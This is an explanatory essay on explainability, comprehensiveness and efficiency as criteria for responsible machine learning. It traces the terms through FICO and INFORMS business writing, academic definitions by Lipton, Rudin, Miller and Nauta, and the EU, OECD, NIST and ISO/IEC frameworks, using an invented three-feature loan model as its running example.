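# Explainability, comprehensiveness and efficiency as criteria for responsible machine-learning models

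## Where the three criteria came from and what they ask

Responsible AI is a loose term for the effort to build and use artificial intelligence within ethical and legal limits. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published dozens of lists of principles for it. Most include explainability, the requirement that people be able to find out how a system reaches its outputs. Comprehensiveness and efficiency are less common criteria that come mainly from writing for businesses, and writers have used both words in several senses.

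### A refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down a loan application because a model puts the chance of repayment too low. The model is a rule that turns facts about the applicant, called features, into a number. Developers usually choose a general form for the rule and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside it until the outputs fit the records of past loans, which is called training. The usual test is predictive performance, meaning how well the outputs match the truth for people who were not in those records.

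An invented model with three features is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let *I* be 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise, let *D* be 1 for low debt, and let *M* be 1 for no missed payments. The model is:

chance of repayment = 0.30 + 0.20*I* + 0.10*D* + 0.10*M* + 0.20*IM*

The last term adds 0.20 only when income is high and the payment record is clean, so a clean record adds 0.10 for someone with a low income and 0.30 for someone with a high one. If the bank lends when the model's output is 0.60 or above, the model can produce eight results.

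| High income (*I*) | Low debt (*D*) | No missed payments (*M*) | Chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | Lend |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | Lend |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | Lend |

The refused applicant has a high income, high debt and some missed payments, which gives 0.50. Anyone with the formula can work out that result on paper, so the model is interpretable, meaning that its form is simple enough for a person to follow. A black box is a model whose working a person cannot follow. This can be because training has set millions of numbers in it, or because it is kept secret. If the bank did not share its formula, this small model would be a black box to the applicant.

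When a model is too complex to follow, developers often use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for an output. One such method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Trust Framework and Maturity Model* describes it as explaining a single prediction by using an interpretable model to approximate the original around that case.

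One form of post hoc explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Compared with an ideal applicant, who scores 0.90, the refused applicant is 0.40 short. High debt accounts for 0.10 of the gap, missed payments for 0.30, and income for none. Compared with an applicant who has none of the three advantages and scores 0.30, the same person is 0.20 ahead, all of it from income. Both attributions are correct, but they would give the applicant quite different impressions. The difference between the ideal applicant's 0.90 and the 0.30 of someone with no advantages is also difficult to attribute, because 0.20 of it belongs to income and payment record jointly and some rule is needed to divide it.

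A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the output to change. This applicant's case has two short ones. The applicant would have scored 0.60 and received the loan with low debt, or scored 0.80 with no missed payments. A bank that gave only the first explanation would be telling the truth, but the applicant would not learn that missed payments had lowered the score three times as much as debt had.

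An explanation can also be wrong. If the bank blamed the refusal on income, many people would find that plausible, even though the applicant's income raised the score in this model. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the model does.

### Two business proposals from about 2019

Scott Zoldi, chief analytics officer of the credit-scoring company FICO, named efficiency as one of three criteria in a three-part series for TechTarget's IoT Agenda site. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for FICO's blog, he called them the "3 E's": ethical, explainable and efficient. The series probably dates from 2019, since its first article cites a jump in e-cigarette use among young people between 2017 and 2018, and FICO lists the summary close to its AI predictions for 2020.

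The opening article, TechTarget's *3 E's of AI*, treats ethics as a matter of hidden bias. Zoldi's main example is close to the loan case. A developer may deliberately leave income out of a model, but the model may still infer it from the brand of an applicant's phone or the size of their purchases. To catch this, someone has to look at what the model has learned, so the first E depends on the second.

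For explainability, Zoldi proposed combining "explainable latent features" with blockchain. Latent features are the intermediate quantities that a model computes from its inputs, and a blockchain is a shared ledger that is hard to alter. These tools were meant to help analysts at companies and regulatory agencies understand the model. Zoldi's summary does not mention the people the model scores.

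The closing article, TechTarget's *The 3 Es of AI*, describes efficient AI as AI that "solves a business problem quickly", which covers everything from shared code to designing a model for the system it will run on. Zoldi presents efficiency as the way a company realises the benefits of the other two Es. The article does not consider that requiring a model to be explainable can make it slower or less accurate.

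Jim Theologes, of the consultancy Elicit, did consider a conflict of that kind. Writing in February 2019 for INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, he proposed that a business choose its model by balancing predictive power, explainability and ease of production, meaning how easily it can put the model to regular use. His example in INFORMS's *Neural networks and the case for efficient modeling, Part 2* (2019) is predicting customer churn, or which customers will leave. His two candidates were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and a neural network, which passes the features through layers of simple calculating units and is much harder to follow.

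The neural network predicted slightly better, but Theologes recommended the logistic regression for two reasons. A company can write it in standard SQL and run it on the data warehouse it already owns, and an analyst can use its coefficients to tell an executive how each variable relates to the prediction. The recommendation depends on the accuracy gap being small, and Theologes does not say how large a gap would have reversed it. He also notes that many companies at the time had no cloud service to host a neural network, so the argument is weaker for companies that now have one.

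Zoldi and Theologes meant different things by "efficient". Zoldi used it for one of three qualities. Theologes borrowed the word from economics to name the balance between accuracy and ease of explanation, so a model could be "efficient" in his sense because it gave up some accuracy to be easier to explain.

### How efficiency dropped off FICO's list

FICO soon changed its list, dropping efficiency. In June 2020 RTInsights (2020) presented Zoldi's favourite topic, explainable AI, as part of a broader need for "Responsible AI". By October 2021 FICO's *Ethical AI* (2021) named four components: ethical, explainable, robust and auditable.

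FICO's *What Is Responsible AI?*, an updated version of a 2021 post, defines the four parts of responsible AI. Robust AI means a well-defined development method: proper use of training and testing data, a sound definition of performance, a careful choice of model type, and processes for stability testing, simulation and governance. Ethical AI means finding and removing bias, including bias that enters through proxies. Auditable AI means the company sets a standard for building models and keeps an unalterable record that each model met it.

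FICO calls explainability "the primary goal" and attaches four questions to it: whether the model was built properly, whether a relationship in it could bring in bias, what the risks of using it are, and when it degrades. A model builder or an auditor would ask these questions, but FICO adds that explanation also matters when a score affects a customer. The last question covers more than most people would expect from the word "explainability", because FICO counts knowing where a model's evidence is thin as a related concept. For example, the refused applicant's 0.50 would rest on thin evidence if the bank's records held very few high-income borrowers with missed payments.

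Parts of the efficiency criterion survived under other names. Zoldi's article on efficiency recommended shared code, automated testing and development processes tied to governance. Much the same practices appear in the later list under "robust" and "auditable", where their stated purpose is control and proof. The later list dropped speed as a principle, along with the limits on computing that a working system imposes.

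FICO has a commercial interest in this advice. Its page on responsible AI invites readers to request a consultation. The trade magazine Retail Banker International credits Zoldi with more than 130 patents, granted or pending, and with a patented use of blockchain for governing model development, the tool FICO prescribes for auditable AI. In FICO's *Analytics Predictions 2019* (2018), Zoldi forecast that ethical AI would be the technology industry's biggest development of 2019 and said his own recent patent work had laid a foundation for it. Theologes closed his article with Elicit's "Geek Nerd Suit" framework, whose three parts match his three criteria. The advice may still be good, and both men wrote from experience of putting models to use. But their lists are the opinions of practitioners with services to sell, not standards, and neither article includes a test of whether models that meet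 the criteria serve anyone better.

### The uncertain origin of "comprehensive"

The word "comprehensive" does not appear in Zoldi's three Es, FICO's four principles or Theologes's balance, and it is unclear who first made it a criterion for models. The closest match in this group of business writing is in TechTarget's reference entry *responsible AI*, which in April 2024 listed "comprehensive testing for bias" among FICO's practices. There, "comprehensive" describes the testing, not the model.

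The entry based its list of principles on the seven characteristics published by NIST, the US standards agency, which include "explainable and interpretable" but neither comprehensiveness nor efficiency. The version online in August 2026, TechTarget's *What is responsible AI?*, keeps the seven in a different order and adds material on the European Union's AI Act. Its advice on black-box methods is also stricter. The earlier text advised developers to "focus on eliminating" typical black-box methods, while the later one tells them to eliminate such methods and use "white box or explainable" ones. Both versions say that principles differ between organisations, and a caption in the later one says that no standard for them exists.

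TechTarget is a trade publisher, but its glossary matters beyond its regular readers because scholars cite it too. *Responsible AI* (2024), a study that maps the research literature by its publications and citations, cites both TechTarget's entry and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. A formulation from business writing can enter academic work this way without anyone having tested it.

Surveys of principle lists confirm that explainability is more widely recognized than comprehensiveness or efficiency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) cites a review in which 28 of 32 guides included explainability. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022) cites an analysis of 36 sets of principles, which found eight recurring themes. One combines transparency and explainability. Others include privacy, accountability and human control of technology, but none covers comprehensiveness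 or efficiency. The two reviews probably cover some of the same documents, so they are weaker evidence than two independent reviews would be. *TRACE* (2026) reports that explainability is a core requirement in the frameworks of Microsoft, Google, IBM and the engineering association IEEE.

Academic definitions give a similar picture. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) reviewed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that set out terms to define "responsible" AI. All five include transparency, and two name explainability separately. One mentions sustainability and performance, which are close to efficiency, but none uses the word "efficiency" or mentions comprehensiveness. The search included only papers that matched a term for privacy, so it was less likely to find work on the cost of computing. Even so, a criterion that most researchers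 took for granted would probably have appeared in at least one of the five definitions.

### What each word leaves open

A demand for a comprehensive model can mean at least two things. It may be about testing and governance, in which case the bank meets it by checking the loan model on all eight kinds of applicant, looking for bias and recording who approved the model for use. This is roughly what FICO means by robust and auditable. Or it may be about the explanation, which would then have to cover everything that determined the output. A refusal letter that mentioned only the missed payments would fail this second demand, however thoroughly the bank had tested its model, because debt also lowered the score. A bank could also fully explain a model it had never tested. Researchers who study explanations have added to the confusion by calling a numerical score "comprehensiveness".

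"Efficient" also has no settled meaning. Besides Zoldi's quick solution to a business problem and Theologes's balance, it has an ecological sense. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) recommends that companies reuse existing models instead of training new ones, compress the models they run, and track the energy and resources they consume. The textbook chapter *Efficient AI* divides efficiency differently, using the example of a photo-search app on a smartphone. The model has to fit in the phone's memory, run fast without draining the battery, and learn from one person's pictures without needing millions of them. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. *Yes we care!*, a proposal for "care labels" on machine-learning methods, notes that desirable properties often trade off against each other, as when a method uses less energy but takes longer to run. A bank that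 asks for "the more efficient model" therefore needs to specify which kind of efficiency it means. In the mathematics of attribution, the word has a separate technical meaning. An attribution is efficient if its numbers add up to the whole difference being explained, as the 0.10 for debt and the 0.30 for missed payments add up to 0.40.

The meaning of "explainable" depends largely on who needs the explanation. Zoldi wrote of analysts and regulators, Theologes was thinking mainly of the executives who sponsor a model and act on its results, and TechTarget's entry refers to telling users why and how a system reached its output. The refused applicant may want to know only the easiest change that would secure a loan, which requires an explanation of one decision. A regulator may care more that, at a cut-off of 0.60, this model refuses every applicant on a low income, whatever their debts and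 payment record. No single refusal letter would reveal that pattern, so the regulator needs an explanation of the whole model.

Writers also disagree about whether a model must be understandable from the start. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction to Responsible Machine Learning* defines explainable AI as the ability to explain a model after its development, and interpretable machine learning as the use of a transparent architecture. By these definitions, the loan formula is interpretable and a neural network with LIME attached is explainable. But *Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping*, a review of methods for measuring plants from images, found that the literature uses the two words interchangeably and that researchers still disagree about the definitions. A bank that promises an "explainable" model may therefore mean either the formula itself or a black box with a second program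 to describe it.

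## How researchers define an explainable model

Researchers have proposed many definitions of an explainable or interpretable model without agreeing on one. Some concern the form of the model, some the person who has to understand it, and some whether the explanation that person receives is true. The bank's loan formula does not meet all of these definitions, even though it has only three features and fits on one line.

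### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished transparency, which means that a person can understand how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which may leave the model's workings obscure. He noted that human decision-makers are interpretable only in the post hoc sense, since people can give reasons for a decision although nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

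Lipton divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the output in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this with the loan formula, but only because it is small. With 300 features and a term for every pair, it would have 44,850 pair terms, too many for anyone to work through. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

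Under Lipton's definition, a model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The 0.10 for low debt has one, but the 0.10 for no missed payments is harder to interpret because the last term makes a clean record worth more for high earners. That term also has a plain meaning, so the formula probably meets Lipton's definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which uses Lipton's scheme to sort models, instead requires that a person can analyse the components independently. The formula doesn't meet that requirement, because the value of a clean record depends on the applicant's income.

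Lipton applies the term "algorithmic transparency" to the training method, for example to whether someone can prove that training will reach a single solution. The formula alone is not enough to judge this, because it does not show how the bank arrived at its numbers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the same term for an open mathematical path from input to output, which the formula has. Researchers who use Lipton's terms can therefore still disagree about whether the same model is transparent.

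All of these tests assume that the reader can see the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) counts access as part of interpretability: whether people can query the model, and whether its developers have released the parameters and code and documented the training. A secret loan formula would do badly by this standard, even if it were simple.

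### Constraints that someone has to choose

Another approach is to make interpretability a condition of training. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) begins with the usual aim of machine learning, which is to choose the parameters θ that make the error as small as possible, and adds a condition:

minimise L(f(z; θ), y) such that f is "interpretable" for h

Here f is the model, z is its input, y is the true answer, L is the error, and h is whoever has to understand the model. The quotation marks are in the original because the formal conditions for a model to be interpretable are still an open question, and the paper proposes to derive them from first principles. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) had already given a formal definition that draws on fields from group theory to the social sciences, but described it as "not universal".

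*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) leaves the conditions to each industry's experts, who list constraints in advance. A model is interpretable only if it meets them all. Suppose one bank's experts require that an advantage never lower the score. The loan formula passes because all its coefficients are positive. If another bank's experts require that each feature contribute separately, the formula fails because of its last term. Such a definition is easy to check, but the experts who write the list still have to settle disagreements about what makes a model interpretable.

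Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that definitions vary. For Rudin, an interpretable model's form is usually constrained so that the model is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the field. Having few features is a virtue in some fields but not in others, so "there can never be a single definition".

### Who has to understand it

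The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, defines explainability relative to an audience. It starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. Because the details that make something clear depend on who is listening, the survey calls an AI system explainable, for a given audience, if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. For example, a bank analyst can read a loan formula, but an applicant who has forgotten school algebra may need someone to put the rule into words before the model is explainable to them.

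This definition does not explicitly require the details to be true, although the survey elsewhere associates explainability with an "accurate proxy" for the decision-maker. By contrast, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines a model as explainable if an explanation exists that represents it accurately, uses language the audience understands and serves the intended purpose. The explanation only has to exist, so the bank's formula would count as explainable even if the bank never showed it to anyone.

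Neither definition tells the bank how to find out whether an audience has understood. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and propose three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. The bank could measure whether its loan officers catch more mistaken refusals when they have the explanations.
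- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and have to say what would change it.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of terms in a formula.

The loan formula does well on the last of these, with only four terms and a constant. It might do less well in a forward simulation. Someone who overlooked the last term would expect the refused applicant to score 0.60 with a clean record, but the model would give 0.80. The predicted decision would still be right, so the result would depend on whether the researchers had asked for the score or the decision.

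Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend stand-ins for human tests mainly for types of model that researchers have already tested on people. Such tests are uncommon. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, usually examples that looked reasonable. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the field, or about one paper in twenty overall.

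Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that a system needs no explanation when its mistakes have no serious consequences, or when long use has shown that it works, as with sorting mail by postal code. They see a need for explanations when people cannot fully specify what they want. For instance, a bank may want to lend fairly but be unable to turn its idea of fairness into a formula.

### What people ask for when they ask why

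In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. One finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind.

The explanation for a refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour who also has a high income and some missed payments, but low debt. The neighbour scored 0.60 and got a loan. The difference in debt fully explains why the bank treated them differently. A colleague with a high income, high debt and a clean record scored 0.80, and here the applicant's missed payments fully explain the difference.

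Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They are good at picking one or two causes out of very many, although biases affect which ones they pick. They also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so a refusal letter that gave only the 0.50 would explain little. These findings are hard to reconcile with a demand for full explanation. A letter that mentioned only missed payments would be incomplete, but it would resemble the explanations people normally give each other.

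### Rudin's objection to separate explanations

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the original model completely, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot rely on any of them.

In the loan model, for example, the rule "The bank lends to people with high incomes" gives the right decision for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. It is wrong only for people with a high income, high debt and missed payments, and the refused applicant is one of them.

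An explanation can also match every output and still misdescribe the model. If all the high earners in the bank's records, and nobody else, owned expensive phones, a rule that used phone ownership in place of income would reproduce every decision, even though the model doesn't use phone ownership. Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems not to be linear, and may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

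The objection is strong against an explanation meant to replace the whole model. If a black box takes three yes-or-no features, an outsider could query it eight times, record the outputs in a table and use the table instead. With thirty such features, the table would have more than a billion rows. Unless someone finds a shorter rule that gives the same outputs, the explanation has to leave something out.

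But an explanation can leave something out and still be correct. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion to Miller's survey, notes that someone can completely explain why one thing happened rather than another without knowing all the causes, because only the difference between the two cases matters. "Your neighbour has low debt and you do not" is a true and complete answer to the applicant's question. The bank could check it even with a black-box model by changing the debt entry and running the model again. But someone has to choose the comparison, and a bank that always compared the applicant with the neighbour would never have to mention missed payments.

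### Accuracy, understandability and efficiency in 2006

A doctoral thesis at the University of Dortmund had already suggested another way to live with an imperfect explanation, which is to mark the places where it may fail. Rüping (2006), in *Learning Interpretable Models*, paired a simple global model with more complex local models that correct it in small, clearly described regions. The user sets a limit τ, below one half, and the chance that a case falls in any of these regions has to stay under it:

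P(C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ) < τ

Each C is one region. For the loan model, the global rule could be "lend to people with high incomes" and the region could be "high income, high debt and missed payments". If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, the region would hold 12.5% of them, so τ would have to be above 0.125.

This answers Rudin's complaint that nobody knows which tenth of the explanations is wrong, but it helps the refused applicant less. Rüping wanted people to be able to understand the global model and the regions, but not necessarily the local models inside them, so the applicant might learn only that the simple rule did not apply.

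Rüping organised the thesis around the "connected, sometimes competing goals of understandability, accuracy and efficiency". These goals resemble the business lists of 2019, especially Theologes's balance of predictive power, explainability and ease of production. But Rüping gives "efficiency" yet another meaning, the time it takes to make a model understandable, which should be short enough for a user to inspect and adjust the model freely.

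Rüping includes accuracy in the list because a model can be easy to understand but useless. Rüping's example is "rhinoceroses can fly", which anyone can understand but hardly anyone believes. Rüping found no general way to define understandability and left users to choose the type of model or measure of complexity that suited them. Size is an unreliable guide to understandability. Rüping cites a case in which experts called shorter decision trees "unnatural" and said they did not "tell enough", although the trees were more accurate than the experts.

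### True to the world, true to the model, or convincing

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. The paper also requires an interpretation to be relevant, meaning that it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

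Suppose that 80% of people like the refused applicant repay their loans. The formula gives them 0.50. The formula is still an exact description of the model, so its descriptive accuracy is as high as it can be, and it remains simulatable in Lipton's sense. But its predictive accuracy for these people is poor, and anyone who used it to learn about borrowers would learn something false. This matters to Murdoch and colleagues because they define interpretable machine learning as a way to extract knowledge about the world from data. A regulator auditing the bank, however, needs to know how the model affects applicants, even where its predictions are wrong, and Murdoch and colleagues agree that descriptive accuracy can matter more in an audit.

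Descriptive accuracy is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote may produce very plausible results, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because persuading people benefits whoever provides the explanation.

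An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Many applicants would find it hard to believe, or plainly unfair, that the loan model rewards a clean record more when income is high, but that description is faithful to the model. If the bank chose its explanations by asking applicants which ones sounded reasonable, it would tend to drop this one and lose the best clue that something in the model needed attention.

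Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility when nobody can read the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers rely on different indirect measures, which make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretations should meet scientific standards by making claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One such claim is "A clean record would raise this applicant's score by 0.30." Anyone with access to the model can test it by changing that one entry and seeing whether the score rises by that much. The test works equally well on a formula and a neural network.

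### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and colleagues drew up a list of twelve qualities that earlier writers wanted explanations to have, called the Co-12 properties. They treat explainability as a matter of degree on each property.

| Property | What it requires | In a refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | The letter does not blame income |
| Completeness | Coverage of the model's behaviour | It gives both debt and missed payments |
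| Consistency | The same explanation for identical inputs | Applicants with the same record get the same reasons |
| Continuity | Similar explanations for similar inputs | A trivial change in the record does not bring new reasons |
| Contrastivity | An answer to "why not?" or "what if?" | It states what would have secured the loan |
| Covariate complexity | Features and relationships people can understand | It refers to missed payments, not an internal code |
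| Compactness | Brevity | It gives one or two reasons |
| Composition | A clear format | It uses sentences, not a formula |
| Confidence | A statement of certainty | It states how reliable the 0.50 is |
| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | It suggests a change the applicant can make |
| Coherence | Agreement with what people already believe | The reasons sound sensible |
| Controllability | A way for the user to interact | The applicant can try other entries |

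No letter is likely to do well on all twelve properties. Nauta and colleagues say completeness and compactness may be "diametrical opposites". A complete letter would add that a clean record is worth more to high earners, while a compact one would mention only missed payments. They cite a suggestion to make the content correct and complete first, and only then simplify it for the reader.

Correctness and coherence, their names for faithfulness and plausibility, can also conflict. They cite a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlighted the snow would correctly show how this bad classifier worked, but it would look wrong to anyone who expected it to highlight the animal. Even so, 73 of the papers they reviewed measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence.

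Equally compact explanations can also differ greatly in usefulness. The refused applicant's two counterfactual explanations each involve a single change, but only the one about debt is much help as advice, because an applicant can pay off a debt but cannot undo a missed payment.

Nauta and colleagues deliberately left efficiency off the list of twelve properties, reasoning that the time a method takes to run does not directly affect the quality of the explanation. A method could therefore do well on all twelve and still be too slow for a bank to use.

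### Which disagreements change the model

The disagreement over "interpretable" and "explainable" is mostly about terminology. The Barredo Arrieta survey treats interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explainability as an action the model takes to clarify itself. The physics paper uses interpretability for a model's structure and mechanism, and explainability for its scientific content. A bank could use either set of definitions without changing its formula or its letters.

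Other disagreements would have practical consequences for the bank. If every feature must contribute separately, the bank would have to remove the last term of the formula, which would change some applicants' scores. If interpretability includes access, it would have to give outsiders access to the formula. If the test is whether applicants understand, it would have to run experiments with them, not just count terms.

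Rudin and Lipton differ most on whether a bank should use a neural network to decide on loans. Rudin would have the bank use an interpretable model because the decision is so serious. Lipton would let it keep the network and explain it afterwards, as long as the bank said what the explanations were for and showed that they achieved that purpose.

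## How standards and laws define explainable and trustworthy AI

A bank needs a definition of explainability to comply with a standard or a law, though not to follow the academic debate. Standards bodies usually treat explainability as one part of trustworthy AI, a term for systems that meet a stated list of requirements. European law goes further and gives people like the refused applicant a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can dispute the decision.

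### Three official lists

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Explainability falls under transparency, where the group asks organisations to explain systems and their decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned". The bank would therefore write one account for its auditors and another for applicants, much as the Barredo Arrieta survey's definition implies. In 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers.

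The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, adopted five AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They appear in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is not legally binding. The third principle, on transparency and explainability, asks those who deploy or operate AI to give plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". The next clause asks for information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them, and it does not repeat that exception. A bank that uses a black-box model to refuse an applicant could argue that explaining the model's logic was not feasible, but it would find it harder to argue that it owed the applicant no help in challenging the refusal.

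NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risks, lists the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that TechTarget borrowed for its glossary. A trustworthy system must be valid and reliable, meaning it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It must also be safe, able to withstand attacks and recover from them, protective of privacy, and fair, which includes controlling harmful bias. The other two characteristics are accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. NIST requires validity and reliability for trustworthiness, so a model that predicts badly is not trustworthy, however well the bank can explain it.

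NIST also has its own definitions of "explainable" and "interpretable". Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. For the loan model, the formula would provide explainability, and a statement such as "0.50 means that the bank expects half of such applicants to repay, and it lends only at 0.60 or above" would provide interpretability. Rudin requires an interpretable model to have a form that people can follow, but NIST's definition does not include this requirement. A bank could satisfy it with a neural network, provided that applicants understood what the score meant.

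### NIST's four principles of explainable AI

NIST had already published a more detailed account of explanations, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The principles are explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. They apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable, since NIST accepts that some systems need no explanation.

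The explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so a letter that wrongly gave income as the reason for a refusal would satisfy it. The meaningful principle requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation, and the same letter could satisfy that too. The letter would fail only on explanation accuracy, which is equivalent to faithfulness and requires the explanation to reflect correctly how the system produced its output.

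Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was right. By 2021, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. The principle also allows the amount of detail to vary. For example, a neuroscience professor could explain a finding in detail to a colleague and in outline to an undergraduate without misleading either.

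Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. In NIST's example, a program that classifies birds is given a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. The loan model could fail less obviously with an applicant who has never borrowed. That applicant has missed no payments, so the formula could treat them as having a clean record and raise their score by up to 0.30. If everyone in the bank's records was a borrower, the model has no evidence about this applicant, and the bank should have a person decide instead. FICO makes a similar point about thin evidence, but NIST makes it a principle.

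### Reasons and justifications in the international specification

In September 2025 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. They define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025). They include interpretability under this term because the field's terminology is inconsistent and they want to help organisations comply with rules that use either word.

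In a draft of the specification dated March 2025, ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system relied on it. An explanation can express either one, so giving "reasons" for a decision does not necessarily mean identifying what caused it. Suppose that the loan model ignored debt. The bank could still justify the refusal by pointing out that people with high debts and missed payments often default. This would count as an explanation under the draft's definitions, but it would not meet NIST's explanation accuracy principle.

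The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the decisions an explanation leads to match those the system makes. The earlier rule about expensive phones would score perfectly on this measure, so reporting behavioural accuracy alone would not show that a bank's explanations were faithful.

The draft is more helpful on the term "black box", which it splits in two. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, and an opaque box is one whose structure doesn't let people see how it makes decisions. The bank's secret loan formula would only be closed, so publishing it would solve the problem. A neural network would still be opaque even if its developers published every number inside it.

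### Where comprehensiveness and efficiency appear

None of these five documents makes comprehensiveness or efficiency a principle under that name. The nearest equivalents are in other requirements.

| List | Explainability | Closest to comprehensiveness | Closest to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: seven requirements | Part of transparency | Traceability and auditability | Environmental friendliness |
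| OECD: five principles | Named together with transparency | Traceability, and risk management in every phase of a system's life | Environmental sustainability |
| NIST: seven characteristics | Named together with interpretability | Realistic, documented testing | None |
| Phillips and colleagues: four principles | Subject of the whole list | Level of detail in an explanation | None |
| ISO/IEC: TS 6254 | Subject of the whole document | Completeness of an explanation | No heading for it |

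These documents use both readings of "comprehensive": in the first three lists it concerns testing and governance, while in the two documents devoted to explainability it concerns how much an explanation covers. ISO/IEC list completeness among the "properties of explanation needs", next to the audience's expertise and the explanation's depth. This suggests that the right level of completeness depends on who is asking, and that an organisation need not always maximise it.

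These documents address efficiency only in its ecological sense. The OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024, saying that the subject had become much more important since 2019. Neither the OECD nor the EU panel asks for models that are fast or cheap to run, which is what Zoldi and Theologes cared about. This is probably because companies already have a motive to save their own time and money, but the documents do not discuss the reason.

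### How supervisors treat the trade-off with performance

NIST warns that organisations may have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability. It adds that analysis can show that such a trade-off exists but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. Financial supervisors have to decide how much of this choice to leave to banks.

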